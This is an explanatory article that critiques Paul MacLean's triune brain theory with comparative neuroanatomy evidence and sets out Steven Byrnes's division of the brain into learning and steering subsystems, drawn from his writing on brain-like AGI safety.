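# MacLean's triune brain and Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

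## MacLean's three-part brain and why neuroscientists reject it

The triune brain is a theory of brain evolution that Paul MacLean (1913–2007), an American physician and neuroscientist, developed in the 1960s. According to the theory, the human brain consists of a reptilian, an old-mammalian and a new-mammalian part, which arose in that order and still behave somewhat like three minds. The popular idea of a "lizard brain" comes from this theory. Neuroscientists who study brain evolution rejected it decades ago, though many psychology textbooks still teach some version of it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also rejects it, instead divides the brain into two subsystems, one that learns its content within a lifetime and one that gets its content from the genome. He uses that division to argue about what would motivate a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with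 the full range of human intellectual abilities, if its builders copied the brain's methods of learning and motivation.

### The parts of the brain

The brainstem is the stalk that joins the spinal cord to the rest of the brain. It controls breathing, heartbeat and many reflexes. The hypothalamus sits just above the brainstem and is about the size of an almond. It regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormone release.

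Most of what is visible in a picture of a human brain is the telencephalon, the front part of the vertebrate brain. In mammals, its upper part, the pallium, develops into the neocortex and the hippocampus. The neocortex, a folded sheet with six layers of cells, handles perception, planning and (in people) language. The hippocampus matters for memory of events and for navigation. The lower part of the telencephalon, the subpallium, develops into most of the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in each hemisphere that help select actions. The amygdala, a smaller cluster on each side that is important for learning about danger and reward, develops partly from the pallium and partly from the subpallium.

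Structures in different species are homologous if they descend from one structure in a common ancestor, as a bat's wing and a human arm both descend from the forelimb of an early land vertebrate. A bat's wing and a fly's wing do the same job but arose separately, which biologists call convergent evolution. Much of the case against MacLean depends on which parts of a fish's or a lizard's brain are homologous to which parts of a human one.

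### MacLean's theory

MacLean came to the theory by studying epilepsy patients at the Massachusetts General Hospital in the late 1940s. Their seizures often began with a rush of emotion. He passed electrodes through their noses to record from the underside of the brain, and in most of the 12 patients in one study, the abnormal spikes were largest near the hippocampus. He used a 1937 paper by the anatomist James Papez to explain why a disturbance there would produce fear or joy. Papez had proposed a circuit for emotion that linked the hippocampus, the hypothalamus and the cingulate cortex, a strip on the inner face of each hemisphere.

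In 1949 MacLean named this region the "visceral brain". He recalls in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography* that the name caused confusion because physiologists used "visceral" only for glands and hollow organs. So in a 1952 paper he introduced the term "limbic system" for the limbic cortex, an old ring of cortex around the top of the brainstem, and the deeper structures that connect directly to that cortex.

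MacLean added the other two parts over the following years, and in February 1969 he presented all three in a set of lectures in Ontario. He suggested thinking of them as "three interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence, subjectivity, memory and sense of time and space. After press reports implied that three separate brains ran human behaviour, he chose the word "triune", meaning three in one, to prevent that reading. In *The Brain's Generation Gap* (1973) he insisted that the three are "in no sense separate, autonomous entities", though they can function somewhat independently.

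MacLean's reptilian part, the R-complex, is the basal ganglia. Popular versions often put the brainstem there, but MacLean compared the lower brainstem and spinal cord to a vehicle without a driver and looked for the driver in the forebrain. The anatomical case in his *Evolution of the Psychencephalon* (1982) is reasonable. A stain for the enzyme cholinesterase picks out the same mass at the base of the forebrain in a lizard, a pigeon, a rat and a monkey, and a second technique makes the same structures glow green because they are rich in dopamine. MacLean credited the R-complex with behaviour that lizards and mammals share: defending a territory, hunting, hoarding, forming hierarchies, and displaying to rivals and mates. He saw its influence in people's daily routines, fashion, deception and deference to legal precedent.

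The limbic system is the old-mammalian part, and MacLean attributed the emotions to it. He assigned feeding, fighting and self-protection to a division around the amygdala, and sex and courtship to one around the septum, a nearby cluster of cells. He assigned maternal care, play and the calls that keep mother and young in contact to a third division, centred on the cingulate cortex. The neocortex is the new-mammalian part. In his account, it is oriented towards the outside world and supplies language and abstract thought, while its prefrontal region adds foresight and concern for others.

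### The lesion experiments

MacLean spent years testing the R-complex in squirrel monkeys. One variety greets, courts and threatens with much the same display, in which the animal vocalises, spreads a thigh and shows an erect penis. It also displays to its own reflection, so MacLean could test the behaviour repeatedly under controlled conditions. The display appeared in 82% of trials across 105 monkeys. He then made lesions in more than 115 animals. Removing large amounts of tissue from the limbic system and neocortex often had no visible effect on the display, but damage to the globus pallidus, the output stage of the basal ganglia, could abolish it for weeks or months. The monkeys with this damage were otherwise capable, and some overpowered the dominant member of a colony.

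Experiments on green anolis lizards gave a matching result. The lizards' optic nerves cross almost completely, so each eye feeds the opposite hemisphere. This let MacLean and his colleague Neil Greenberg damage one hemisphere and use the other as a control. A male with a damaged R-complex took no interest in a rival he saw through the eye that fed the injured side, but he performed the full challenge display when he saw the same rival through the other eye. Lesions elsewhere in the hemisphere did not affect the display.

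MacLean and Michael Murphy also removed the neocortex from newborn hamsters. The animals grew up to mate, rear young and follow a normal daily routine. Hamsters that also lost the cingulate cortex never played, and the females mothered poorly.

These findings show only that displays depend on the basal ganglia in a lizard and in a monkey, which is interesting given how distantly related the two animals are. They do not show that the basal ganglia store the display. MacLean himself described the critical site in monkeys as a point where several neural systems converge, and a lesion at such a point can stop behaviour that other regions generate. Lesions also cannot show that the basal ganglia date from the first reptiles or the limbic system from the first mammals. MacLean relied on comparative anatomy for those dates, and specialists think this is where he went wrong.

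### Sagan and the 1990 book

The theory reached the public well before MacLean published his full account, *The Triune Brain in Evolution*, in 1990. The astronomer Carl Sagan relied heavily on the theory in *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), which won a Pulitzer Prize. In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020), the psychologists Joseph Cesario and David Johnson and the neurobiologist Heather Eisthen credit Sagan with a major part in bringing it to readers outside universities.

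Opinion on MacLean's theory was divided. *Lucky Triune Brain*, Pogliano's history drawing on MacLean's papers, quotes John Durant, a professor of the public understanding of science, who in 1990 judged the theory to be probably the most influential idea in postwar brain science, at least in the public's view of the subject. Pogliano counts Anton Reiner, who reviewed MacLean's book in *Science*, and C. B. G. Campbell, who reviewed it in *American Scientist*, among those who found its contents outdated.

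### The parts did not arrive in sequence

If MacLean's sequence were right, an animal whose ancestors branched off before the first reptiles should have no reptilian part and certainly nothing like a cortex. Lampreys are a good test because the ancestors of these jawless fish split from ours about 520 million years ago, some 200 million years before reptiles appeared.

*Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (Cisek, 2019) reviews physiological studies of lampreys. Lampreys have basal ganglia, with circuits that match those of mammals in every detail studied so far. They also have a pallium, part of which contains a map of the visual field, maps of the body surface, and a motor area where weak electrical stimulation evokes a wide range of movements.

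The evidence on the basal ganglia is firmer than the evidence on the lamprey's sensory and motor areas. Those areas lie in the ventrolateral pallium, and their layout resembles that of the dorsal pallium in jawed vertebrates, the region homologous to the neocortex. Cisek allows that convergent evolution could have produced the resemblance, but he thinks inheritance from a common ancestor is more likely because the connections, synaptic properties and neurotransmitters also match. Even if he is wrong, lampreys still have a pallium, and the basal ganglia are still far older than the reptiles MacLean named them after.

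Evolution mostly changed the size and form of brain parts that vertebrates already had. Cesario and colleagues compare this to the bat's wing, which is a modified forelimb rather than a new appendage. Some of MacLean's wording fits their view. He wrote of a forebrain that "expands along the lines of three basic formations", and he knew that reptiles have a rudimentary cortex. But he also made two claims that are true only if the formations evolved one after another. He called the limbic system as a whole an inheritance from early mammals, and he described the three formations as "countless generations apart".

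### Living species do not form a ladder

MacLean used living lizards as stand-ins for an ancestor of mammals. He acknowledged more than once that no existing reptile is in the direct line to mammals, but he chose lizards because some fossils on or near that line had skeletons much like a monitor lizard's. However, the lineages that led to lizards and to mammals separated more than 300 million years ago, and lizard brains have been evolving since then for as long as human brains have. A feature that lizards and monkeys share may well come from their common ancestor, but the lack of a feature in lizards is poor evidence that the ancestor lacked it.

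The ladder also fails as a description of complexity. Cesario and colleagues point out that complex nervous systems evolved many times on separate branches, including in octopuses, some insects, and certain sharks, bony fishes and birds. Rodents did not become primates by acquiring extra structures. William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell published a well-known criticism of this ladder thinking in comparative psychology in 1969, the year of MacLean's lectures. The ladder is hard to avoid even for people who reject it. Cisek warns that the species at the edge of his own evolutionary tree look like an ascending scale only because of the drawing's layout.

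This is an objection to MacLean's method of inference. It leaves open that he might have sorted the structures correctly by luck.

### The groupings fail

The hypothalamus is the clearest case against MacLean's evolutionary order. He placed it in the limbic system, his old-mammalian part, because it has thick, direct connections with the limbic cortex. Cisek places its origin far earlier. He draws on work on larval sea squirts and on amphioxus, a small wormlike relative of the vertebrates, to reconstruct the nervous system of the early chordates, the group from which vertebrates arose. In his reconstruction, it consisted mainly of a rudimentary hypothalamus, a hindbrain that drove swimming, and a spinal cord. The telencephalon, including the basal ganglia, would have grown later out of a region of that early hypothalamus. If this is right, a central piece of MacLean's second layer is older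 than his first. The reconstruction is indirect, since it rests on anatomy and gene activity in living animals, but every living vertebrate has a hypothalamus, which already rules out a mammalian origin.

Much of the limbic cortex also has origins that predate mammals. The hippocampus develops from the medial pallium, which Cisek traces to early vertebrates. MacLean came close to conceding this in his autobiography, where he describes only the cingulate division of the limbic system as having no clear counterpart in reptiles.

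MacLean used that division to explain family life, but most birds feed and guard their young without a mammal's cingulate cortex, and so do crocodiles and some fishes. Chicks also call to their parents. Only mammals nurse their young, and the hamster experiments connect mammalian mothering with the cingulate cortex, but they cannot show that parental care in general depended on a mammalian layer evolving first.

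### Emotion and cognition are not in separate parts

MacLean's division of labour also conflicts with later work on the human brain, which Steffen, Hedges and Matheson (2022) review in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*. Emotional responses involve the neocortex and the brainstem as well as the amygdala. In the cingulate cortex, emotional and cognitive responses are intertwined. The insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain, registers heartbeat and pain and helps to shift attention between the body and the outside world. The hippocampus, where Papez thought emotion began, is mainly important for memory. Antonio Damasio and G. W. Van Hoesen argued as early as 1983 that limbic structures serve attention and memory, and that areas outside the limbic system have a decisive role in emotion.

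Steffen and colleagues reject the idea that the three parts work independently, but this part of the criticism does not apply to MacLean, who denied full independence from the start. His recordings from more than 14,000 cells showed that sight, hearing and touch all reach the limbic cortex. He also argued that the neocortex depends on the limbic system for any feeling that something is true.

The evidence contradicts MacLean's assignment of emotion to one part of the brain and reasoning to another, though some of it is weak. Brain scans that show two regions active at the same time prove little, because the regions may still do different jobs. The hippocampus provides better evidence. People with damage to it cannot form new memories of events, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is an organ of emotion. Steffen and colleagues also propose their own model, in which the brain's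 main job is to predict the body's needs. That model is much more contested, and the case against MacLean does not depend on it.

### What reptiles have in place of a neocortex

All vertebrates have a pallium, but only mammals have a six-layered neocortex. A reptile's cortex has three layers, most of a bird's pallium forms clusters of cells, and the pallium of fish and amphibians has a simpler arrangement still. Critics of MacLean sometimes overcorrect by saying that all vertebrates have a cortex. MacLean was right that mammals have something distinctive, but he wrongly treated the neocortex as an addition to a brain that had nothing homologous to it.

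In *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá and colleagues (2026) mapped the pallium of the red-eared slider turtle and the Madagascar ground gecko. They labelled proteins and gene transcripts that mark different types of neuron, and traced the regions through development and in older animals. Both species have medial, dorsomedial and lateral cortical areas, a medial amygdala, and a large ridge that bulges into the brain's fluid-filled cavity. The researchers conclude that the last common ancestor of reptiles, birds and mammals already had these territories.

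The two reptiles also differ from each other, so there is no single "reptilian brain" even among reptiles. The pallium has a pronounced thickening that runs along most of its length in the turtle but is confined to the front in the gecko. The gecko also has a nucleus, probably for processing chemical signals, that the turtle lacks. In the turtle embryos, the team detected no intermediate progenitors, cells that in mammals divide again before producing neurons and so increase the number supplied to the neocortex. This finding fits the idea that mammals enlarged and rebuilt an old region by changing how it develops.

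Specialists still disagree about how to divide the pallium. The most familiar scheme has four divisions:

- the medial pallium, which in mammals becomes the hippocampus
- the dorsal pallium, which becomes the neocortex
- the lateral pallium, which becomes the insula and a neighbouring structure, the claustrum
- the ventral pallium, which becomes part of the amygdala

A rival scheme adds two more divisions. Another, based on birds, replaces sharp divisions with a continuous gradient of cell populations. The choice of scheme affects which part of a bird's or lizard's brain counts as homologous to which part of the neocortex, and Jiménez and colleagues say all the proposals are still under discussion. None of them supports MacLean's sequence, because in all of them the pallium existed before mammals did.

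### The theory in textbooks

Cesario and colleagues checked 20 introductory psychology textbooks published between 2009 and 2017. Of the 14 that mentioned brain evolution, 12 contained at least one error of the kind critics describe, such as claiming that new brain structures were laid over old ones or ranking animals on a scale from simple to complex. The other two gave the account that comparative neurobiologists accept. The sample is small, and a book could make one of these errors without endorsing all three of MacLean's parts. Still, the best-selling textbook in the field compared the brain to a landscape in which new strata cover the old.

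The same critics found that neuroscientists tend to cite MacLean's experiments, while people outside neuroscience tend to cite the triune brain. The critics suspect that the theory has done some harm in psychology, for example in research on willpower. A child may sensibly eat one marshmallow now instead of waiting for a second if the adult who promised the second has proved unreliable, and other animals face similar trade-offs. Under the triune theory, the child's choice looks like animal impulse beating human reason. This example illustrates how the theory could mislead, but the critics do not measure how often it has.

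Popular usage no longer matches even MacLean's model. Salon's *No, you don't have a "lizard brain"* (2020) quotes a political writer who calls the amygdala the lizard brain, but MacLean put the amygdala in the old-mammalian part.

### What MacLean's defenders can save

MacLean has kept some scientific admirers. The psychiatrist Detlev Ploog, who had worked with him in the 1950s, argued at a 2002 symposium that the triune brain was the most useful concept for linking psychiatry, neuroscience and the social sciences. Gerald Cory and Russell Gardner edited a 400-page volume in MacLean's favour that year, and replied that he had been asking large questions about human behaviour while his critics cared about technical detail. That reply is weak, because the whole theory depends on a technical detail, the date at which each structure appeared.

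Jaak Panksepp, who wrote the foreword to that volume, accepted that the triune brain simplifies the anatomy. He had a better reason for valuing it, which was that MacLean had insisted, when few others did, that human emotion depends on old circuits that people share with other animals. Panksepp studied emotion in animals, largely by stimulating sites below the cortex with weak electric currents. Stimulation at particular sites, many in the hypothalamus and upper brainstem, produces organised rage, fear or exploration, and the sites correspond across mammal species. He also found that young rats without a neocortex still play, much as MacLean had found in hamsters.

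That much survives the objections, at least as a claim about behaviour. Panksepp and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux disagreed on a separate question, whether activity in these circuits is enough for an animal to feel anything. The claim about behaviour does not depend on dividing the brain into three parts. The circuits Panksepp studied run through regions that every vertebrate has, and they work with the cortex in any intact animal. Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist who studies brain evolution and who knew MacLean, told Pogliano that the theory rested on a long-abandoned view of evolution as progress. He added that "theories don't have to be right to be useful", and that MacLean's had led to useful research.

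## Byrnes's division between learning and steering

Byrnes divides the parts of the brain by whether they learn their content or get it from the genome, regardless of when they evolved. He is a former physicist who works at the Astera Institute, a foundation in California. He set out the model in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of 15 posts that he has revised several times, including substantially in January 2026. The series is about how people could safely use an AGI built on the brain's methods, which he calls "brain-like AGI", and six of the posts are about neuroscience.

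### Learning from scratch

An algorithm learns from scratch, in Byrnes's sense, if its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through learning within a lifetime. His second post, *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, gives the example of an artificial neural network, which usually starts with random values for its adjustable parameters and outputs garbage until training changes them. Another example is a new flash drive, which holds no information until someone saves something on it. Similarly, animals benefit from being able to recall past events, but a newborn has hardly any to recall.

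Byrnes proposes that the cortex, the striatum (the input stage of the basal ganglia) and the cerebellum are all memory systems in this sense, though some are very elaborate. At first, their signals help the animal no more often than random signals would. Learning may begin before birth, since a fetus already receives sounds and sensations from its own body. Its retinas also produce waves of spontaneous activity, which might serve as practice data.

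Learning from scratch does not make the cortex a blank slate, because the genome still supplies the learning rules, which determine how experience changes the connections, and the rules for what signal to send given what the cortex has learned so far. It also sets the architecture, meaning which areas connect to which, and hyperparameters such as the speed of learning, which can differ between areas and change with age. All of this could be complicated. Byrnes writes that even a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms would count as learning from scratch, though he doubts the real one is like that. His hypothesis only rules out a cortex that starts with ready-made skills or knowledge.

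Learning from scratch can produce behaviour that people would rightly call innate. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge how good a song sounds but contains no instructions for singing one. A learning algorithm could work out how to sing by trial and error, and all birds of that species would end up with similar songs.

"Plasticity" is a much broader term, covering lasting changes in any part of the brain. When a mouse keeps winning fights, a circuit in its hypothalamus changes and the mouse becomes more aggressive. Byrnes regards this change as a simple tally in a circuit that the genome has otherwise specified. Another hypothalamic circuit permanently increases rats' appetite for salt if they repeatedly run dangerously short of it.

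*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) rewrites the explanation of this point, comparing plasticity to the variables in a computer program. Nearly every program changes some stored values as it runs, but few programs are learning algorithms. One rough test is whether the system would work better after training if someone scaled it up. A neural network probably would, but the question makes little sense for a tally of fights. Byrnes accepts that there could be a grey area, but says the real examples he comes across fall clearly on one side or the other.

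### The two subsystems

Byrnes calls the parts of the brain that learn from scratch the Learning Subsystem, and estimates that they make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. They include the whole pallium, which contains the neocortex, the hippocampus and part of the amygdala, and the striatum, defined broadly to include another part of the amygdala. The pallium and striatum together make up about 80% of the brain. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, adds about 10%.

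The rest is the Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes has moved the boundary since 2022, when he put the whole telencephalon in the Learning Subsystem and estimated its share at 96%. In 2024 he removed the pallidum, the output stage of the basal ganglia, because he now saw parts of it as an extension of the brainstem's arousal system. He also removed the thalamus, which works closely with the cortex but does other things too. He expects further small exceptions.

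Byrnes compares the contents of the Steering Subsystem to "business logic", a programmers' term for code that carries out specific real-world requirements, such as the rules in tax software. An animal's requirements are those of its species, such as making digestive enzymes when it eats or running from a certain kind of shape. The Steering Subsystem can carry out some of these reactions without the Learning Subsystem. This suits reactions that an animal needs from birth, or that could kill it if they went wrong once.

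The Steering Subsystem is named for its other job, sending training signals to the Learning Subsystem. The most important of these signals is reward. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns by trial and error to get more reward, and a reward function determines how much it receives in each situation. Byrnes calls the components of the brain's reward function innate drives. One makes pain bad, and another makes eating good when the animal is hungry.

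People and squirrels have broadly similar learning algorithms in the cortex but learn very different things. Byrnes attributes this mainly to their different training signals. In his deliberately oversimplified example, the human brainstem sends a reward for high social status, while the squirrel brainstem sends one for burying nuts in autumn. Engineers can likewise train the same algorithm to play either chess or Go by changing the reward and the data.

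### What the genome can and cannot wire up

Mice innately run away from expanding dark shapes overhead, which often mean that a bird is diving at them. Byrnes argues that if the visual cortex learns from scratch, evolution cannot build this reaction by genetically specifying a connection from the cortical neurons that represent the shape to a circuit for running.

The genome can direct the growth of a connection between two types of cell or two places in the brain. But the type and place of a neuron in the visual cortex do not fully determine what it will come to represent. That also depends on the starting connections, which Byrnes thinks are random at a fine scale, and on what the mouse sees. The neurons that represent the dark shape will therefore differ even between littermates, and some mice may have no neurons that represent it, so the genome has no fixed target to attach the reaction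 to. Similarly, a flash-drive factory could wire a lamp to any memory cell, but it could not make the lamp light up whenever a customer opens a photograph of a dog, because nobody at the factory knows where the photograph will be stored.

The argument applies to any learned concept. The genome cannot specify which neurons will represent "descendants", and some people never acquire the concept. It therefore cannot hardwire a direct desire to have many descendants, even though such a desire would seem evolutionarily useful.

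The mouse can react this way because its brain has a second visual system. The superior colliculus, in the upper part of the brainstem, also receives signals from the eyes, but its detectors are largely innate, so the genome can connect the one for expanding dark shapes directly to the circuit for running. The visual cortex builds a far richer model of the same scene. Taste also has two systems, one in the cortex and one in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. The Steering Subsystem seems to receive smell signals through its own small pathway.

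In his book *The Accidental Mind*, the neuroscientist David Linden treats this duplication as clumsy design by evolution. Byrnes disagrees because each system does something the other cannot, and he writes that he would put two sensory systems into an AGI.

### How the subsystems communicate

The superior colliculus can detect a dark shape but not a debt or an insult, which can also make a person's heart race. So the brain also needs a route from learned concepts back to innate reactions. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors provide this route.

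Byrnes uses "thought" to mean whatever pattern of activity the cortex is in at a given moment, which might be a plan, a memory or a perception. A Thought Assessor is a learned circuit, usually in the striatum or amygdala, that takes this pattern as input and predicts the upcoming value of one Steering Subsystem signal. One might predict goosebumps, another the release of the stress hormone cortisol, and another crying. Byrnes suggests there could be hundreds or thousands of these assessors.

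This gets around the genome's problem because only one end of the circuit needs a fixed target. The genome can specify that a cluster of cells connects to the innate circuit for goosebumps and receives corrections from it. Many cortical neurons feed into the cluster at first, and learning keeps the connections that help it predict goosebumps and weakens the others. Two people can then get goosebumps from different music through the same genetically specified cells.

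In Byrnes's model, the two subsystems interact in a continuous loop:

1. The cortex produces a thought.
2. The Thought Assessors convert the thought into a set of predictions, which Byrnes calls a scorecard.
3. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger, taste and so on. It triggers bodily reactions and produces a signal called valence, which represents how good or bad the thought is overall.
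4. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and can control behaviour. If it is negative, the thought fades and the cortex produces another.
5. The Steering Subsystem sends its actual signals back to the Learning Subsystem, and the Thought Assessors adjust their predictions to match.

The Steering Subsystem often has no independent evidence about whether a prediction is right, so its circuits act on the prediction. Someone holding a cracker starts to salivate before tasting it because a Thought Assessor predicts salivation, and that prediction triggers the salivation. When the Steering Subsystem does get direct evidence, its innate circuits can override the prediction.

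Byrnes uses this to explain a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a teenager. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder with nothing to hold on to. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly vanished, and he later enjoyed working on ladders. According to Byrnes, the Thought Assessors kept predicting fear and the body kept producing it, until an innate circuit that limits how long an alarm can last shut it off. The Thought Assessors had predicted fear but now received a signal of calm, and they learned from the error.

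### Coming to want cake

One of the Thought Assessors predicts valence itself, and through it an innate drive can turn into a desire for something in particular. Byrnes takes wanting cake as an example. Suppose a hungry child has never eaten cake. The child's Steering Subsystem has no concept of cake, but its taste circuits respond to sugar, and sweet food produces a reward. A simple update rule shows how the idea of eating cake could acquire value:

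V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the value that the Thought Assessor predicts when the child thinks of eating cake, r is the actual reward, and α is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that each experience corrects. If V starts at 0, with r = 1 and α = 0.5, then after the first cake V is 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. After the second it is 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, and after the third it is 0.875. The remaining error halves each time. If the fourth cake tasted foul, so that r = −1, V would fall to about −0.06.

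The rule is only an illustration. In Byrnes's full algorithm, many predictors run at once, and each one also learns from changes in its own later predictions.

Now suppose the child passes a bakery after the third cake. The idea of eating cake comes up, the Thought Assessor predicts a high value, and the Steering Subsystem has no evidence against it. The thought therefore gets a positive valence, persists, and leads to thoughts about going in and asking for a slice. The child now has an explicit goal and a plan, although the genome specified only that sweet food is good when one is hungry.

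The concept of eating cake is active both when the child tastes the cake and when the child sees the bakery window, so the value learned from the taste also applies at the window. It does not have to spread backwards in tiny steps from one moment to the other. Byrnes makes the same point about going out for lunch, and he thinks a single meal can be enough for the brain to make the connection.

### From tickling to jokes

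Social feelings are harder to explain than a taste for cake because no sense organ detects status or respect. Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that the brain had evolved many specialised training signals, explains Byrnes's answer for general readers in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. He imagines feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. In Byrnes's model, the shame comes largely from a negative signal in the Steering Subsystem, which has no representation of a scientist or of admiration. Thought Assessors have learned which situations tend to come before that signal, and they now respond to the learned idea of an important colleague.

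Byrnes explains laughter in more detail in *A Theory of Laughter*. He accepts an old view that laughter evolved as a signal of play, like a dog's play bow or the ultrasonic chirps that Panksepp and his student Jeffrey Burgdorf recorded from rats while tickling them. Play lets young animals practise for dangerous situations, and the signal makes a play-fight less likely to turn into a real one. Byrnes proposes an innate circuit, probably in the hypothalamus or brainstem, that triggers laughter when it receives some evidence of danger, stronger evidence of safety, and evidence that the animal is in company. By "evidence" he means innate signals, such as those that speed up or slow down the heart, rather than conscious beliefs.

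Tickling meets the conditions almost directly. An unexpected touch on a vulnerable place such as the neck sets off an innate startle reaction, while the presence of a trusted person is evidence of safety. If the touch becomes too intense, the danger signal outweighs that evidence and the child pushes the hand away.

Words have no innate connection to danger, but people can learn to associate them with it. A child who is scolded or laughed at feels innate alarm, and the child's Thought Assessors learn to predict that alarm from the concepts active at the time. Years later, a story about somebody else's blunder activates some of the same concepts. Some Thought Assessors then predict a little alarm, while others predict calm because the listener is among friends. Both predictions reach the innate circuit that responds to tickling, and the listener laughs. Broken taboos, confusion and mild insults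 can cause alarm in the same way.

In Byrnes's theory, laughter does not require a joke. He cites the psychologist Robert Provine, whose team listened to Americans talking in public and judged only 10–20% of the comments made just before a laugh to be even slightly humorous. A typical comment before a laugh was "I'll see you guys later!"

Byrnes came to the rule by introspection and cannot say which neurons carry it out, but Marblestone writes in Asterisk that experiments with tickled rats have found such circuits.

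### How the division compares with MacLean's

Byrnes calls the triune brain "rubbish", citing Cisek's evidence that the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three parts. But he admits that his own model resembles it. He likens the Steering Subsystem to the reptilian brain, and the Learning Subsystem to the limbic system and neocortex combined.

| Brain part | MacLean | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
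| Brainstem | Lower brainstem outside the three parts; popular versions call it reptilian | Steering |
| Hypothalamus | Old-mammalian | Steering |
| Striatum | Reptilian | Learning |
| Pallidum | Reptilian | Partly Steering, the rest uncertain |
| Amygdala | Old-mammalian | Learning |
| Hippocampus | Old-mammalian | Learning |
| Neocortex | New-mammalian | Learning |
| Cerebellum | Outside the three parts | Learning |

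Byrnes's division resembles the popular version of the triune brain theory more than MacLean's own. Byrnes puts the striatum, the largest component of MacLean's reptilian part, in the Learning Subsystem with the neocortex. He also splits the limbic system, putting the amygdala and hippocampus in the Learning Subsystem and the hypothalamus in the Steering Subsystem with the brainstem.

Byrnes credits Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscience writer and AI entrepreneur, with helping to lead him to the two-part division. He also names the AI researcher Dileep George and Elon Musk as people who describe the brain in a similar way. He objects to their use of MacLean's terms "old brain" and "new brain", because he thinks both subsystems existed in simpler form in the first vertebrates, half a billion years ago, and have both grown more elaborate since. The closest match he has found is George Ellis and Mark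 Solms's *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), which draws a similar boundary between "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" domains.

He also compares the two subsystems to "two interconnected gears in a single machine", and rejects the idea that they are rivals, with reason on one side and animal urges on the other. A hunger striker, for example, wants both food and freedom. Byrnes traces both desires to innate drives in the Steering Subsystem, and both also depend on what the person has learned. Popular versions of the triune brain would assign the desire for food to the lizard brain and the desire for freedom to the neocortex.

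## Does the two-part model avoid the faults of the triune brain?

Byrnes could be wrong about when each part of the brain evolved and still be right about which parts learn from scratch. Much of the evidence against MacLean therefore doesn't count against Byrnes's model, because it concerns when the parts evolved, which MacLean's theory depended on. But Byrnes also makes some claims about evolutionary history, and his model has a weakness MacLean's lacked, because it requires the cortex, striatum and cerebellum to start out with no useful content.

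### Old parts and new parts

Evidence from lampreys supports Byrnes's view that the first vertebrates already had both subsystems. Lampreys have pallial cells that are probably homologous to excitatory neurons in the mammalian cortex, according to *A lamprey neural cell type atlas illuminates the origins of the vertebrate brain*.

The two subsystems look less equal in age when we go back before the vertebrates. Bennett (2021), in *Five Breakthroughs*, agrees with Cisek that the hypothalamus and hindbrain came first, and adds a midbrain to these early structures. The pallium, basal ganglia, tectum, cerebellum and thalamus appeared with the vertebrates. In Bennett's account, the hypothalamus already had neurons that marked stimuli as good or bad. These neurons came to control dopamine, which the new pallium and basal ganglia used to learn which places and actions led to reward. If so, the core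 of the Steering Subsystem is older than most of the Learning Subsystem.

This brings back an old brain and a new brain, but in a much weaker sense than MacLean's. The new part was in place before fish had jaws, so it does not distinguish people from lizards. Bennett's list of new structures also spans both of Byrnes's subsystems, because it includes the tectum (the superior colliculus in mammals), which belongs to the Steering Subsystem.

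Even the hypothalamus has changed a good deal. In *Whole-genome duplication shaped cell-type evolution in the vertebrate brain*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared gene activity in single brain cells from humans, mice, lizards, lampreys and amphioxus. Most amphioxus neurons resembled several families of vertebrate cells rather than just one. The growth of the vertebrate cortex might have distorted this comparison, so they examined the hypothalamus separately. Some amphioxus cells do similar jobs to cells in the mouse hypothalamus, such as releasing hormones, but their key transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on and off) are different. They conclude that most families of vertebrate brain cells arose in the lineage leading to vertebrates.

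The absence of a pallium before vertebrates is also uncertain. Earlier researchers had found little activity of telencephalon genes in amphioxus embryos and larvae. In *The dorsoanterior brain of adult amphioxus shares similarities in expression profile*, Benito-Gutiérrez, Gattoni and colleagues (2021) looked at adults and found three of the main genes active together near the top front of the brain, with two others dividing the region into upper and lower zones, much as in the vertebrate telencephalon. They suggest that this region and the vertebrate telencephalon descend from a single region in an ancestral chordate. That is compatible with what Zhu and colleagues found, since an old region can acquire new cell types. But gene activity cannot show whether the ancestral region learned anything, so the tissue may be older than the Learning Subsystem.

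### The fly's mushroom body

Byrnes looks for learning from scratch even further back, in the common ancestor of vertebrates and insects, which lived 600 to 700 million years ago. Fruit flies learn which smells predict reward or punishment in a part of the brain called the mushroom body. Smell signals also reach a second region, the lateral horn. Byrnes compares this arrangement to the two sensory systems in mammals.

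In his introductory series, Byrnes writes that the mushroom body and the human cortex seem to be homologous. In *Dopamine supervised learning in mammals and fruit flies*, he more cautiously calls a homology with part of the mammalian forebrain possible, cites two differing proposals, and finds the matching mammalian algorithm mainly in the striatum. In *Striking parallels between the dopaminergic systems of flies and mammals*, Jovanoski and Waddell also compare the mushroom body to the striatum, but describe its network as similar to the cerebellum. These comparisons give three candidates for the mammalian counterpart, so similarity of function is a poor guide to ancestry.

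The better evidence for homology comes from gene activity, much of it in the marine worm *Platynereis*. This worm is an annelid, like earthworms, and also has mushroom bodies. *Evolution of bilaterian central nervous systems* describes overlaps in gene activity between the worm's mushroom bodies and the vertebrate pallium. For example, the gene *Wnt5/8* is active in both, and in each case it flanks an area where the gene *Hh* is active. *Molecular and morphological analysis of the developing nemertean brain indicates convergent evolution* calls such claims "highly tentative" at best because they compare only two distant groups.

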